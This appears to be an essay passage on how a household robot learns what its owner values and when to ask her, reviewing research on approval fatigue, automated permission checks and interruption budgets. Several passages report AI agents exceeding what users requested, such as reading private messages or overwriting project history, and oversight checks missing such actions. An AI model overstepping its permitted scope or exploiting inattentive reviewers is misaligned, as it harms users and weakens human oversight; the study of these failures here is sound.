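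Sometimes a person does something that none of the robot's candidate objectives can explain. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that can detect this. It estimates β, the reliability of the person's choices, together with her objective. If β is low for every objective, her choices look random to the robot, probably because its objectives leave out something she cares about. In their example, a person keeps pushing a robot's arm down so that it carries a cup close to the table, but the robot has no feature for height above the table. Its estimates of β are low, so it can avoid learning the wrong objective from the push.

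Suppose an owner keeps ten upcoming tickets and throws away ten expired ones. If the robot ignores dates and considers only whether she wants all tickets or none, the best explanation is that she chooses at random, so β, the robot's estimate of how reliably her choices follow her preferences, falls to almost zero. The robot could then ask her about the same ticket on two different days. If she gives the same answer both times, she probably isn't choosing at random, and the robot should look for a feature it has missed.

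The method can't detect the original problem, because "tickets are litter" fits all 98 discarded tickets. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong model may fit what the robot has seen so far, especially if the robot considers many possible objectives. Milli and colleagues' check for missing features, which a robot uses to decide when to keep obeying, has the same weakness, and only more varied evidence can expose the error.

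A robot can look for gaps in its evidence before anything surprising happens. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) sort the features of a task into those the person has taught well, those she has taught poorly and those that don't matter. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its conclusions about the poorly taught ones and assumes the rest have almost no weight. It then asks the person to compare two movements that differ in a poorly taught feature and tells her which feature to concentrate on.

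In simulation, discarding the unreliable conclusions improved the robot's performance over a standard method by 13.0% after five questions, and by 30.8% in the most favourable case. In a study with 12 people, the robot also learned their assigned objectives better. Naming the feature improved learning further and made the questions easier to answer, although some participants disliked concentrating on one thing. The researchers told the robot which feature the person had taught poorly, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify that feature itself.

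The method also needs a list of possible features. If event dates are on the list, a robot can identify that all 98 tickets were expired and ask about the first upcoming one. Otherwise, it has no way to detect that anything is missing. A language model could suggest event dates as a feature before the robot starts, much as FLEX adds a feature after a correction, but no list will contain everything that gives an object sentimental value.

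### When to start asking again

A robot should go back to asking when its owner does something that is impossible or very unlikely under its model. Freedman and colleagues recommend falling back on a safe default when the person makes a choice that wasn't on the robot's list of possible choices. For choices that are only unlikely, the robot can reserve some probability that its model no longer fits.

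Suppose the robot reserves a 1% probability that its model of her no longer fits, and assumes that in that case she would keep half of her tickets. After 998 discarded tickets, the old model gives a kept ticket a probability of 0.1%. If she keeps one, the probability that the model no longer fits jumps from 1% to about 83%, and the robot starts asking. Without the reserve, the robot would have raised its probability that she values the next ticket only from 0.1% to 0.2%, and would have kept throwing tickets away. With the reserve, a longer record of discarded tickets makes the robot quicker to notice a change.

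But the robot has to see her keep a ticket, and it can't if it throws them all away first. It could ask about one ticket in 20 at random, as Plaut and colleagues' algorithm sometimes does in familiar situations. But if she didn't notice the losses, it would throw away 19 upcoming tickets on average before it asked about one. The weekly box is safer, because she can find the first upcoming ticket before it is thrown away. The robot should also ask when an item differs from everything it has seen in some way that might matter, such as a date in the future, even if its model gives that difference no weight.

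### A trial in real homes

Most of these experiments used simulated people, and none followed a household for months. A long trial would come closer to settling whether a robot can learn enough by watching. For example, robots in 100 homes could spend a year predicting what their owners would want done with each item and recording their confidence in each prediction, without throwing anything away. The owners would make their own decisions. Anything they discarded would go into storage, and they would reconsider a sample of it a few months later. The researchers would have to assume that an owner's second decision is closer to what she values than her first, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

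If observation works, the robots should be wrong about 1% of the time when they assign a prediction a 99% probability, including predictions about items they rarely see. If they are wrong much more often, and another six months of observation doesn't help, something is missing from their models. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, researchers would need 299 correct predictions in a row. Few people own that many tickets, so researchers would have to combine results from many homes, and the average error rate could be low even if the robots were often wrong about an unusual owner.

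The trial could also measure the robots' influence on their owners. In half of the homes, chosen at random, the robots would act on their predictions and put what they removed into storage. If those owners wanted to keep fewer things at the end of the year than the other owners did, the robots had probably changed what their owners wanted.

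## Whether people's answers stay reliable when they are asked often

A robot has to ask its owner about whatever it can't learn by watching her. Most of the calculations so far assume that her answers are correct and that the hundredth question is no more of a burden to her than the first. Both assumptions fail if she develops *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention when people have to approve many actions. Much of the evidence comes from programmers, because AI agents that write software can ask them for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

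### Programmers who approve almost everything

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software. In its manual mode, it asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

People can approve 97% of requests without being careless. An owner who says "discard" to 98 candy wrappers in a row, for example, may have looked at every one. To check whether people are paying attention, researchers have to include a request that people ought to refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command.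 Approving it had no harmful effect.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and would have allowed six that they refused. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Anthropic makes the product, and it published the figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automated check. The fall from 17% to 5% is between different groups of testers, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who click quickly get through more requests, so the later group may have included more of these testers. But even early in a session, five out of six testers missed the command, so a long session can't be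 the whole explanation.

People did better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. Plain descriptions of each action may have helped. Some of the approvals were reasonable. For example, 88% of this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

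### When a question does more harm than good

Suppose the owner always agrees to discard a worthless ticket, but stops only a fraction *s* of the discards she would regret. With the usual payoffs, asking is worth

(1 − p) − 50(1 − s)p − 0.5 = 0.5 − p − 50(1 − s)p.

If we use the testers' 13.6% for illustration, asking is worth 0.5 − 44.2p, discarding is still worth 1 − 51p, and leaving the ticket is worth 0. Asking is better than discarding only when p is above 7.4%, and better than leaving only when p is below 1.1%, so it is never the best choice. The robot should discard the ticket when p is below about 2% and otherwise leave it alone.

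| Share of wrong discards she stops | Value of asking | Asking is best when p is between |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 − p | 1% and 50% |
| 89% | 0.5 − 6.5p | 1.1% and 7.7% |
| 75% | 0.5 − 13.5p | 1.3% and 3.7% |
| 59.6% | 0.5 − 21.2p | 1.7% and 2.4% |
| 13.6% | 0.5 − 44.2p | Never |

She has to stop more than 51% of wrong discards before asking is ever the best choice.

A robot that trusts careless answers can do worse than one that never asks. At p = 30%, the trusting robot expects asking to be worth +0.20. If the owner stops only 13.6% of wrong discards, asking is worth −12.76, because without asking, the robot would have left the ticket where it was.

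If the robot treats a careless "discard" as a considered answer, it will become too sure that she doesn't want old tickets, just as it would if it treated her silence as approval. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Let the Agent Do It?* that permission systems avoid treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. In their survey of software practitioners, 33.6% of the 107 who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. A "keep" from such people is much better evidence than a "discard", because someone who approves everything out of habit would never say "keep".

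### What wears attention down

Clinicians have dealt with frequent computer alerts for much longer than programmers have. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied about 1.27 million reminders to 112 primary-care clinicians about vaccinations, screening and other recommended care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder with each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

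These results suggest that repetitive or closely spaced requests are a bigger problem than the passage of time. An owner might answer one sensible question a day for years and still pay attention. But Ancker and colleagues measured whether clinicians accepted reminders, not whether they were right to accept them, and clinicians often have good reasons to override a reminder.

The clinicians tended to dismiss requests, while the programmers tended to approve them. Both groups may have chosen the easiest response. A robot's designer could therefore make "leave it" the easiest answer, so that an inattentive owner ends up with a cluttered shelf instead of a missing ticket.

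People also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the cases contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This is a problem for a robot that asks whenever an answer is valuable. For tickets, a correct answer is most valuable when p is about 2%, where the right answer is "discard" 49 times out of 50. If the owner missed 30% of valued tickets at that point, asking would be worth 0.18 instead of 0.48.

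A question can therefore reduce the value of later ones. Suppose the owner stops 90% of wrong discards at first, but this rate falls by one percentage point with every question. After 39 questions it is down to 51%, and asking is no longer worthwhile. If the robot had asked all those questions about candy wrappers, it could no longer usefully ask about tickets. If it still had to ask about 20 tickets, each with a 5% chance of being valued, one extra question now would add 20 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 to the expected loss, which doubles the usual penalty for asking.

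Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated reviewer fatigue with 125 actions by a coding agent. In one version, the reviewer made no mistakes in the first 50 reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. The share of dangerous actions that got through was 39% when the reviewer checked every action and 22% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 72%. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and did not measure it in people, so the best share to review in practice could be quite different.

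### Replacing the owner with an automated check

Anthropic's solution, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was to ask users less often. A language model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed command, then applies more than 20 default rules against actions such as irreversible deletion. Users can change the rules and list the systems they trust. If the check blocks a command, the agent looks for another approach, and it goes back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

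These rules cover actions that would be risky for almost anyone. The check removes permission requests without learning what a particular user values. A similar check in a home might stop a robot from throwing away a passport, but not a creased concert ticket that the user values, because no general rule would protect it.

Even in software, the check sometimes misjudges what users intended. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends careful human review where mistakes could have serious consequences.

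A general check could still help at home by handling the passports and medicines, leaving the owner more attention for questions that depend on her own tastes.

### Interruption budgets

Another way to protect her attention is to cap the number of questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested such *interruption budgets* on eight language models in four kinds of customer-service task. They also measured how demanding the questions were:

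attention cost = the sum over all questions of (1 + reading effort + avoidability)

A language model scores reading effort and avoidability, each from 0 to 1. A question is avoidable if, for example, the user has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. Without a cap, the agents asked 2.84 questions per session on average.

| Maximum questions per task | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
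|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

Zhang and colleagues also report that the capped agents kept 86% to 94% of their total reward. These figures look better than those in the table because agents earned much of this reward without asking anything. Limiting agents to one question lost about half of the reward that asking had added.

Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%. Having the agent check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers worked better. Within the same budgets, this reduced that demand by a further 13%, and most of the questions it removed were of little value. When the agent reviewed its questions without that record, it discarded good and bad ones alike.

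Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions and judged which was more tiring. They chose the one with the higher attention cost 75% of the time. Avoidability alone predicted their choice almost as well, at 73.6%, but question length was little better than chance, at 56.7%. An owner may therefore prefer a long question about a ticket to a short one about a wrapper she has already discussed. But the annotators only read the conversations, and the users who answered the questions were simulations that couldn't get tired.

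If the owner limits how many questions the robot can ask each day, the robot should look around the room first and then ask the questions with the highest value of information. If it is allowed three and uses them all on cups before it finds a ticket, it can't ask about the ticket and should leave it alone.

### When in a task to ask

An answer can help only with decisions the robot hasn't already made. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit on the value of information at time t:

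VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t))

C(t) measures how far the agent has already committed itself by acting without the missing information. They tested the idea by removing a detail from a task's instructions and supplying it after the agent had completed a set fraction of the work. This table shows how often the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts at short tasks that used software tools:

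| Missing detail | Given at the start | After 10% | After 30% | After 50% | After 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| The input, such as which data to use | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 25% | 33% |

Learning the goal helped a great deal in the first tenth of the task and much less afterwards. Information about the input helped until about halfway, but only slightly after the first tenth. These results come from only 18 combinations of task and model for goals and 28 for inputs. Gulati and colleagues' other results don't support their claim that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. In software repair, agents that learned the goal after 90% of the work succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it.

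Agents that could choose when to ask did not ask early. Each model was tested in 100 sessions on office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of them, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may time their questions better.

A home robot told to "tidy the room" should find out before it starts whether that means clearing the floor or preparing for guests, because the answer affects almost everything it does. A question about one ticket can wait for a convenient moment as long as the robot leaves the ticket alone, since C(t) stays at zero until the robot throws it away. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason.

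### A few large questions or many small ones

Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single commands. A plan contains many decisions, so a user has more to object to. If a user objected to each step 3% of the time, independently, a plan with 16 steps would draw at least one objection 39% of the time. The gap therefore doesn't show that people examine plans more carefully, which would be a reason to ask larger questions.

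Another kind of large question sets a rule for a whole category. One group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. They received 10.9 requests on average, compared with 18.0 for people who were asked to approve every action. Fewer requests did not make them more careful. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested behaviour, and when the assistant asked them about such an action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the other group. Yan recruited extra people for this group after the original random assignment, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

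When a robot asks for a rule about old tickets, their owner might answer "ask me each time", as people often did about their personal data. If she carelessly answers "throw them all away" just once, she could lose her whole collection. A rule is safer if the robot shows her some of the tickets it would cover, including the ones she is most likely to want.

How often a person should check also depends on whether mistakes affect later steps. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents whose early mistakes could spoil the rest of a task. A program placed checks during the task to minimise the expected time spent checking, finding errors and redoing work. Participants finished 13.54% faster than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred the checks during the task. In an earlier interview study, one participant said that checking every step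 would be worse than doing the task themselves.

Sorting tickets is different because a mistake about one ticket doesn't affect the next, so a single review at the end can work well. The weekly box provides that review. But if the owner catches only 13.6% of the robot's mistakes and the robot discards whatever she overlooks, putting a ticket in the box is never the best choice either. The robot should keep any ticket she hasn't explicitly told it to discard.

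People may also change how they supervise as they gain experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. Interrupting works if the user can see a mistake coming, but an owner in another room can't stop a robot before it throws away a ticket.

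### Questions that show what the robot has learned

People can't answer well if they don't know what they are agreeing to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, it found approval requests that showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. In 80 reports, including a few of those 31, users had turned on automatic approval.

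A question can also show a person how much the robot already understands. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, give the example of a robot that knows where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question for the robot might compare a low movement that stacks the dishes with a high one that doesn't, but the person would then wrongly conclude that the robot still doesn't know where the dishes go. A better question shows two movements that both stack the dishes but differ in height.

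Their robot chooses the question that maximises

information gain + λ × the probability the person assigns to what the robot has actually learned.

A larger λ puts more weight on keeping the person informed. The robot estimates that probability by assuming that the person looks at its last few questions and concludes that the robot is unsure about any feature that varies between the options. In an online test, 50 people correctly identified from a robot's questions alone what it did and did not know.

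Habibian and colleagues had ten people teach a robot arm three tasks, with eight questions per task. Participants saw no significant difference between what the robot learned from the new questions and from purely informative ones, but they found the new questions easier to answer. In a second study, also with ten people, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. Participants were unsure whether it had learned any of their preferences when it asked the informative questions, but when it asked the new ones, they correctly recognised that it had learned everything except the cup.

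A tidying robot could do the same by showing the owner two old tickets, one from a band whose tickets she has kept before and one from a band she has never mentioned. She would see that it can already tell the concerts are over and is now asking about the bands. If it showed her one old ticket and one upcoming one, she would realise that it did not understand dates, and could correct that general mistake instead of answering another hundred questions. These studies were too short to show whether such questions also keep people attentive for longer.

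### What nobody has measured at home

None of these studies measured how accurately people answer a home robot after weeks of questions. An owner may do better than the paid testers because she recognises her own belongings and cares about losing them. She may do worse if she is cooking or talking to someone when the robot asks. EgoAsk found that many people liked answering questions while they tidied, but that doesn't show whether their answers would stay accurate.

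Researchers could photograph people's belongings and have the owners decide, before the robot arrives, which ones they want to keep. The robot could then ask whether to discard those items, mixed in with many others, and ask more often in some homes than in others, without throwing anything away. Researchers would need answers about roughly 96 valued items to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share of wrong discards that owners would stop. If one item in 50 is valued, that means about 4,800 questions. They could save time by making valued items a larger share of the questions, but people miss fewer of the things they are looking for when those things are common, so the owners would probably seem more reliable than they are.
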